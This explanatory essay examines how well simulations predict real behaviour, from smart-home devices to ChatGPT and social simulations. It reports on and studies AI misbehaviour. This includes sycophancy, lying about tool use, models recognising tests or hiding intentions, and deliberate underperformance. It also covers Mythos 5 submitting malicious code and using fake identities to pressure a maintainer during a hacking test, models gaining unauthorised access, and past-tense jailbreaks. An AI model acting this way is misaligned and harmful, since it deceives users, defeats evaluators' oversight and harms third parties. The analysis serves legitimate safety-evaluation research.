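| The system reports the command complete at the moment of the check | 240 |
| The software shows the correct state at the moment of the check | 20 |
| The camera shows the light in the correct state at the moment of the check | 42 |
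| The light is in the correct state after it has had time to settle | 0 |

Some checks came as little as a twentieth of a second after the command. The 42 failures that the camera caught all involved turning a light off, and the light was still on when the check took place. The researchers summarise such errors with a conditional probability:

false clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

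The risk was 42/240, or 17.5 per cent, for what the camera saw at the moment of the check. For the settled result, the observed risk was zero, with an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent by the rule of three. The simulator therefore predicted well whether the light would eventually go out, but not what an agent would find if it checked immediately. A brief delay hardly matters with a lamp, but an agent that relies on an early check could act on false information.

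The home also behaved in ways that a programmer might not think to include. After someone switched a television on by hand, the software kept showing it as off for more than two and a half minutes. Opening and closing a door 20 times caused its sensor to record 85 changes instead of the expected 40.

Adding a second simulator did not help. The researchers ran it on 160 of the trials, and its results matched the first simulator's whenever both produced a result. It advanced time in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not assess the 40 trials with the earliest checks. If testers had required a pass from both simulators, the false clearance risk would have fallen from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent, but only because they would have left out those 40 trials. Like separately written versions of a program, two simulators can share the same omission, so their agreement may add little evidence.

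A modest number of real measurements was more useful. Zhan and colleagues used them to predict how often lights would fail in a new arrangement, where a door sensor switched a lamp. The approvals in this test came from the home's own software running with virtual devices. The researchers scored each prediction by the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so lower scores are better.

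| Basis for the prediction | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting nearly every approval | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average failure rate for each arrangement and checking time | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| SimVerity's risk profile, which also separates types of check and on from off | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Past delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |

Using real measurements worked better than trusting the approvals in every case. But in the second set, when curtains kept the light steady, the simple record of each device's delays clearly beat SimVerity's profile, so the experiment doesn't show that the profile is the best method.

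The failure rates also apply only to this home. Two other sites with different equipment had no false clearances for reported or settled states in 200 trials. The relays there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it, so there was no period when the software could be wrong. The cameras at those sites were too slow to check for brief failures of the light itself. A company that validated a simulator in one home would therefore need to repeat at least some measurements in homes with other equipment.

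### Is an experiment better evidence than a simulation?

The camera recorded the lamps' delays even though nobody had put those delays into a model. In *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, Roush (2017) bases a general argument on this feature of experiments. The argument compares an experimenter and a simulator builder who have the same question, skill, tools and background knowledge.

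Roush's main example is an experiment that Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden reported in 1909. They fired positively charged alpha particles at thin gold foil to see how the atoms would deflect them. The deflection depended on how positive charge is distributed inside an atom. Nobody knew this, but the experimenters did not need to, because the gold atoms deflected the particles anyway. A few particles bounced almost straight back, and Ernest Rutherford later explained this by proposing that atoms have a small, dense nucleus.

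Someone simulating the experiment in 1909 would have had to program in a guess about the distribution of charge, and the result would have shown what followed from that guess. They could have tried several guesses, but could not have learned from the simulations which was true. Roush concludes that the simulation is "always one step behind", because its builder needs more background knowledge than the experimenter to reach the same answer.

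This advantage depends on two conditions. First, the answer must depend on something the experimenter doesn't know and doesn't need to know to interpret the result. Second, the sample and the thing people want to learn about must be of the same kind, in a way that makes them likely to share the unknown feature. Gold in a laboratory meets the second condition because gold atoms share their basic structure. Tyres of one model can meet it too, because a factory makes them all alike. The monkeys in the TGN1412 case did not meet it, because their immune cells lacked a receptor that turned out to matter.

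Roush accepts that a simulation is as good as an experiment if no unknown feature affects the answer. An experiment may still be useful for checking that nothing is missing, because people can know enough to build an accurate simulation without being sure that they do.

Other philosophers deny that experiments have any general advantage. Parke (2014) argues in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* that the value of each method depends on context, so nobody should dismiss a result because "it's only a simulation." Parke accepts that scientists should currently trust tests of a new drug combination on mice or volunteers more than a computer model of the body. But the reason is that they know so little about such drugs, which does not justify ranking experiments above simulations across all of science.

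Parke argues that an experiment isn't better than a simulation just because its sample is made of the same material as its target. Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* since 1988, and researchers have used them to draw conclusions about both mutation in disease-causing bacteria and bursts of rapid evolution in the fossil record. The *E. coli* resemble other bacteria much more closely than they resemble the animals that left fossils, so we can't judge how strong either conclusion is just from knowing that it came from an experiment.

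Roush agrees that shared material is not what matters, since a ball and a tyre can both be made of rubber and behave quite differently. The remaining dispute is whether experiments still have any general advantage over simulations. Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg, whom Roush discusses, point out that some simulations are better than any experiment people can carry out on the same question. For example, a computer model of the weather can be more informative than a small physical model made of the same materials as the atmosphere. Roush replies that this compares the simulation with a poor experiment, when the fair comparison is with an equally good one, even if nobody can perform it yet.

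That reply protects the principle but makes it less useful to someone who has to choose a test. A regulator considering solar geoengineering, for example, cannot run a harmless experiment on a second Earth. Roush acknowledges that cost, feasibility and ethics mean scientists rarely have an equal choice between experiment and simulation, but thinks the principle should discourage them from giving up on difficult experiments. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) examines simulations at the Large Hadron Collider and also rejects the idea that simulation and measurement have equal standing. It lists seven requirements that a simulation must meet before it can stand in for an experiment, but says that meeting all seven does not guarantee that it can.

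An experiment also has to include the surroundings that matter. A refrigerator running in a laboratory in 1928 contained real CFCs, with all their unknown properties, but the laboratory had no ozone layer for them to damage.

Roush's argument covers only simulations that try to answer a definite question about the actual world, not those that explore possibilities or suggest experiments. A simulated premortem environment can serve both purposes. If it produces an unexpected crash, engineers can try to reproduce that crash on a test track, so the simulation is useful even if its model of traffic is imperfect. But if a company cites the absence of simulated crashes as proof that the car is safe, it is answering a definite question, and its answer depends on what the simulator's builders left out.

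## How well has simulation predicted the behaviour of AI models after release?

AI developers test a new model before release, then learn within days how it behaves with millions of users. That behaviour often differs from what they saw in testing. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evaluation gap, meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

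Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to. A model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut, which inflates its score, and in some experiments models have performed below their real ability. A good score on one thing can also hide a problem with another. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Testers also cannot try all the ways people use models. For example, researchers have got past some models' safeguards just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

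### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault called sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

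OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had known before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of test questions | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Experts talking to the model | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

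The company had to weigh good numbers against a few experts' impressions, and it went with the numbers.

The user trial was a small staged trial in real use, so lack of realism was not the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model would do well on all of these. One of the changes in the update had also trained the model on the same kind of ratings. The trial therefore had the same weakness as a test oracle built from the programmers' own mistaken specification, because it counted the fault as a success. OpenAI believes that training on these ratings and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

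OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test results look good. A sycophancy test should catch the same fault next time but will not catch a fault nobody has thought to test for.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried to find unlisted faults before release, and to forecast how common the known ones will be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

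1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit has just found. The share of replies with a particular fault becomes the forecast for real use.
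5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation stops after one reply, so the recorded users do not need to react to the system being tested, as drivers in a recording of traffic would need to. This also means the simulation cannot show harm that builds up as a user and the new model respond to each other. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But their graders looked for faults only in the last reply, so slower harms could still matter.

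The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to become dependent on the chatbot. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a web search. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

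### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was a set of tests that OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 categories. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common, at least when the change was large. In the categories that both methods covered, 13 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the older tests predicted seven (54 per cent). Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests could not show any change.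 Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes this large.

The simulation was less accurate when the researchers included small changes. Of all 27 changes in the nine shared categories, it predicted 20 correctly, compared with 16 for the older tests.

Forecasting the actual rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the real rates, but this is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some faults are about a hundred times as common as others, and repeating the previous rates would reproduce most of that pattern.

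These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
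| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate more than tripled, an increase that a developer who assumed no change would have missed. However, the simulation also predicted that GPT-5.4 would invent facts half as often as GPT-5.2, whereas GPT-5.4 invented them more often.

The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The rate was forecast to fall but instead tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given an estimate about three times too low.

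To compare the methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If a fault appeared in k of n real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score was:

score = −[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n

The simulation had a lower, and therefore better, score than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common faults heavily influence this average. The simulation was much better at forecasting lies about tools and much worse at forecasting invented facts, and these two differences almost cancelled out. Without the invented facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

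The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI reasonably considers these categories the most important to get right. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. A developer sees only the forecasts, and has to decide whether a surprising one is a warning or a mistake. In the published figures, eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the last known rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of these cases and in the opposite direction in three. Such forecasts are useful for prompting further investigation, but too unreliable to be the basis for releasing a model or holding it back.

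The published scores come from forecasts registered after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a new set on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first set did slightly worse on average than assuming no change. It did better than the older tests, but by a margin that could easily have been luck. After seeing the results, the team also corrected two errors in its comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and, because of it, do not treat their advantage over the older tests as confirmed.

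### Finding a fault that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking was also the simulation's main success at discovery. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. When they later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing the model.

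This result comes closest to the purpose of a simulated premortem environment, because nobody had to suspect the fault in advance for the audit to find it. But it involves a single, fairly common fault, and the researchers judged the audit's success in retrospect. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, so the model's release gave no further chance to test whether the simulation could discover faults.

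It is unclear whether the method would have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy. The replayed conversations would probably have included people describing doubtful ideas, and an audit might have shown the model praising those ideas. The 20 categories now include encouraging emotional reliance, one of the concerns OpenAI raised about the GPT-4o update. But the simulation forecast that this fault would become slightly less common in GPT-5.4, and it became about two and a half times as common.

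### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs, or because people's conversations change after release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by repeating their simulation of GPT-5.4 with conversations people had with it after release. Any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated conditions. This form of simulator validation is possible only after release.

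Differences between the simulated and real conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the researchers had reproduced the conditions perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Some of the errors were consistent from one model to the next. The simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. A developer can partly correct for a consistent bias like this by comparing one simulation with another instead of with real use.

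Changes in people's conversations mattered less than the researchers had expected, although misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would help.

Conversations may matter more for other releases, since these four models were similar and people used them in much the same product. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Old conversations would have contained too few such requests. This problem would be worse for a model that could do something quite new, because people cannot have asked the old model to do it. The method therefore works best for modest improvements to a familiar product, much as regulators can predict a new airliner's reliability from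 its predecessors.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

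| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated release | Older alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classed the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | At least 98.9% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning considered oversight or grading | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 62% to 76% |

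The copy also recognised ordinary coding and mathematics tests as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the time. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". It mistook real conversations for tests mainly when people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A replayed conversation looks more realistic than an invented scenario because everything the model reads before it replies is real. But the comparison covers ordinary chats, which rarely give a model a chance to do serious damage. Developers also want to know what a model would do if it could disable its own monitoring or steal a password. Real conversations seldom include such situations, so testers have to invent them, and a model may then recognise that they are invented.

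The last two measures also depend on the model's written reasoning. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and the graders use that reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, or learn to hide their intentions.

### Simulating an agent's tools

AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act through tools. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in a single job to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment, which researchers often cannot recreate. If they let an unreleased model use the live systems instead, it could leak information or delete files.

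OpenAI's solution was to have another language model generate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent. They gave the simulating model the record of the original job, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. When the agent ran a command that needed no outside system, the simulating model could run it on the copied code and return the real result.

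To check realism, the researchers showed another model a real ending and a simulated ending for the same job and asked which was real. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated ending half the time. Without the extra information, the model chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5 per cent of the time.

That is close to ideal, but the same model, GPT-5.4, both invented the responses and judged them. A judge may overlook mistakes that it would make itself, just as separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's own jobs, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use, which is a stronger check. They also forecast that its successor, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more often in most categories, but they do not report how that forecast turned out.

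### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI has access to recent ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat most of this work. The researchers therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Other researchers had made it in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish what they wrote.

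Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75, but they were still useful. They correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could have been due to chance.

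An outside auditor could use such forecasts to spot a large problem or to question a developer's figures, but not to confirm a precise rate. The forecasts may also work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because WildChat's conversations were with ChatGPT.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even with perfect realism, a simulation can reveal only what happens in the conversations it replays. Suppose that a model fails catastrophically in one conversation in 10 million. The chance that at least one such failure appears among a million simulated conversations is:

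1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The researchers would see nothing about nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, they would need 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, and they might not notice it from one appearance. When Williams and colleagues calculated what their audit of GPT-5.4 could rule out, they assumed they would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure this rare at least ten times, researchers would need about 157 million conversations.

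A failure that occurs about once in 10 million conversations would still happen about 50 times a week if each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2025 had only one conversation a week. OpenAI says its current method is limited to faults that occur about once in 200,000 messages or more often.

Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the riskiest conversations and then weighting the results to correct for this, as testers of driverless cars do with hostile traffic. They point out that this would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that the old conversations never call for. OpenAI therefore still tests for severe failures directly.

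### Realism against containment

Those tests deliberately put a model in a dangerous situation. The more closely the situation resembles the real world, the more informative the results are, but a model with real tools and connections can also do real harm.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could hack into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs involving seven models. In each run, the model had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters developers use to block hacking, to find out the most the models could do.

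In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within an hour.

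People disagree about what this shows about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argues that talk of rogue AI hides the decisions of the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour very seriously because agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen methods that nobody authorised.

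The setup clearly contributed, since faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. This suggests that the model mattered too, although the runs were not fully independent because some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

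The incident also complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that models behave better when they recognise a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Believing that nothing is real could therefore make a model behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, or the stated belief could be an excuse that the model would also give in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

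Models have also been wrongly told that a test was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which its models were told that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them. In each test, a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and the fourth incident was discovered only later.

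AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It no longer gives models open internet access by default, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes, but in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Monitoring barely reduces a test's realism if the model cannot detect it, so it is the easiest of these changes to justify.

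Testers lose more information when they cut off the internet. They can safely learn whether a model submits malicious code by letting it attack a copy of a public software project, as OpenAI does with copied code and simulated tools. But the attack in July was stopped by a human maintainer who looked at the code and refused it. To find out how often such an attack would succeed, testers would have to simulate the maintainer too, and their answer would depend on how well they could predict that person's behaviour.

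## Can simulated societies show how people will respond to a technology?

Predicting how one software maintainer would respond to an AI agent's code is already hard, and the effects of a transformative technology depend on how millions of people respond to it and to one another. Some researchers therefore propose simulating the people as well as the technology.

### Agent-based modelling

In an agent-based model, each simulated individual, or agent, follows its own rules, and the programmer runs the model to see what the whole population does.

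In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example about riots that works equally well for a new technology. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to use an app, and each will start once enough others have. The first person needs no other users, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person starts, which persuades the second, and eventually everyone uses the app. Now suppose the second person needs two other users instead of one. The first person starts and nobody follows. The average number of other users people need has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the app has one user instead of 100.

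Someone who reasoned only about the average person would miss this, which is a good reason to simulate individuals. It also means a small mistake about individuals can ruin the forecast.

Agent-based models can be very large. MIT Media Lab researchers have worked with a New Zealand research institute to simulate that country's 5 million citizens. But in traditional models, modelers have to specify in advance how each agent will react, and nobody knows how people will react to a new technology.

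In the newer kind of simulation, the researcher describes a person and a situation, and a language model generates what that person might say or do. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses this method to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, and mentions another project that simulated a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents. The agents can respond to situations that no programmer wrote a rule for, but it is harder to know why they respond as they do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews the field and concludes that researchers have not validated these simulations enough. Poor validation is an old weakness of agent-based modelling, and the review suggests that language models may make it worse.

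### The Explore Policy proposal

Explore Policy, a small group, wants to build a simulation in which policymakers can try out responses to AI. *Decision Engines* (Huang, 2025) sets out its case. Forecasters often express the danger of AI as a single number, such as a 1.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, but a government can't work out what to do from that number. Huang would rather identify the conditions that must coincide before something bad happens. For example, wider access to computing power, weak data protection and incentives to monopolise might together lead to mass surveillance. A government could then try to remove one of those conditions, although this would help only if the same result could not come about in another way.

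To find such routes, the group plans to build a virtual town of 200 to 400 agents based on interviews with real people, and to follow it over several years as AI spreads. Users could change conditions, such as how unequal the town is at the start, and compare the paths that follow. They could also choose an outcome and have the program search for paths that lead to it. One outcome the group gives as an example is a probability of AI takeover above 90 per cent.

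Like the search for crashes in simulated traffic, the second mode could find a dangerous sequence of events without showing how likely it is. Its results would also depend on how the program scores each run. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to find good combinations of AI policies. The scores combine the views of members of the public, experts' estimates of cost, and a language model's assessment of how much harm each policy would prevent. If the language model is wrong about the harm, the search will favour the wrong policies.

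Explore Policy illustrates its idea with two imaginary societies of 5,000 people. In the more equal one, AI raises employment by 5 per cent within three years, while in the less equal one employment falls by 15 per cent. The group acknowledges that these examples do not come from real simulations and are only meant to show what a simulation could offer. This matters because the examples contain precise figures and one of their conclusions is labelled "Finding". The group therefore has to rely on other people's work to support its proposal, mainly an epidemic in a computer game, a virtual town of 25 agents and a study of about 1,000 interviewed people.

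### An epidemic in a computer game

The idea of rehearsing in virtual worlds is older than language models. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Rehearsing the Future* (2007) pointed out that players can face the same crisis repeatedly and try something different each time. Its main example was *Stop Disasters*, a United Nations game in which players have limited time and money to prepare a community for disasters such as floods and earthquakes. The article suggested similar games about pandemics and self-aware AI. It said these games could help people see how their choices might play out, but would not tell them what to do. It also warned that the games' value depends on how plausible the underlying model is.

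On September 13, 2005, an update to *World of Warcraft*, an online game with about 4 million players, introduced a monster that infected its attackers with a disease called Corrupted Blood. The designers meant the disease to stay in one remote area, but players could teleport to a city while still infected, and their animal companions also carried it. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and guards caught the disease but were too strong to die, so they kept spreading it. Weaker characters died, other players revived them, and they caught it again. The company tried to quarantine infected players, failed, and eventually reset its servers.

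In *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, the epidemiologists Lofgren and Fefferman (2007) were most interested in how the players behaved. Some players with healing powers rushed to infected areas to help, and may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infectious characters alive and then carrying the disease elsewhere themselves. Epidemic models would have struggled to capture this, because even the most ambitious agent-based ones used data about how people behave when there is no epidemic. Fefferman told Reuters (Fox, 2007) that earlier modellers had considered whether people would stay in a quarantine zone, but never what would happen if outsiders went in and then left.

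Lofgren and Fefferman concluded that researchers could design outbreaks inside games to learn about human behaviour. They cautioned that players may take more risks when their characters can come back to life, that nobody had recorded the 2005 outbreak to research standards, and that any lesson from a game would need checking against real epidemics.

Another epidemiologist, Hanage (2007), objected in *A pox on virtual plagues* that characters in the game acquired no immunity and met one another in unrealistic ways. Hanage accepted that behaviour changes during an epidemic but saw no reason to prefer evidence from a game to evidence from real outbreaks such as SARS.

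Hanage was right about the quality of the evidence, but Lofgren and Fefferman were right about the gap in how models handled behaviour. According to Breban and Vardavas (2026), in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, most twentieth-century models treated behaviour as fixed, and Covid-19 made the limits of that assumption very clear. PC Gamer interviewed Lofgren early in the pandemic for *The researchers who once studied WoW's Corrupted Blood plague*. Critics had objected that real people do not infect others on purpose, as some players had. Lofgren thought that knowingly ignoring the risk of infecting others came close to doing so.

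Explore Policy argues that the Corrupted Blood outbreak validates agent-based modelling of AI's effects. But the surprising behaviour came from human players, not programmed agents. The outbreak shows that programmers leave important behaviour out of their models, and that real people in a virtual world can sometimes reveal it. It provides no evidence that language models would do the same. The group also plans to test whether its simulation reproduces historical cases such as this outbreak, but language models were probably trained on accounts of it, so they could reproduce it from memory.

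### A believable town

*Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, describes a virtual town, Smallville, where a language model played 25 residents. Each agent kept a record of its experiences, drew conclusions from them and made plans. One agent started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. According to Huang, news of the party reached 13 of the 25 agents through conversation, and five turned up.

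This is impressive because nobody had scripted the invitations. But the researchers were trying to produce believable behaviour, which they measured by interviewing the agents and having 100 people compare the answers given by several versions of each agent. Those people could judge whether an answer was plausible, but there was no real town to compare with Smallville, so the results don't show that the agents can forecast how real people would behave.

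### Comparing simulated people with real ones

The same research group later compared agents with real individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer survey questions as each person would.

Huang writes that these agents replicated 85 per cent of people's real survey answers, which misreads the figure. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had divided the agents' accuracy by the consistency with which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since revised the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column here applies the same division to the revised results:

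| Source of the answers | Answers that matched the person's own | Compared with people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation based on demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation based on the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation based on the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

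The interviews clearly helped to predict people's answers, but a score of 85 per cent on the adjusted scale is less remarkable than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent. The interviews did not help to predict what people did in economic games with real money at stake. In those games, no version of the simulation was noticeably better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

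Agents tend to do worse when the questions are new. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language-model copies of particular people. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies, on topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and compared the twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes.

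The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers averaged only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On a separate measure of accuracy, the twins scored 74.8 per cent, while the same model with no information about the person scored 73.4 per cent and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes the twins about as good a guide to the public's average view as a survey of ten people.

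*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest of these tests. The researchers registered their predictions in July 2026, before a survey of residents in and around Baltimore had begun, so the model could not have memorised the answers. They built 1,271 simulated residents from the previous year's respondents and had them answer 22 new questions. They then ranked the questions in several ways, such as by average answer, and compared the simulated rankings with the real ones. They also split the real respondents into two halves and compared those, to see how far chance limits agreement.

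| Basis of the ranking | Correlation between simulated and real rankings | Correlation between two halves of the real sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |
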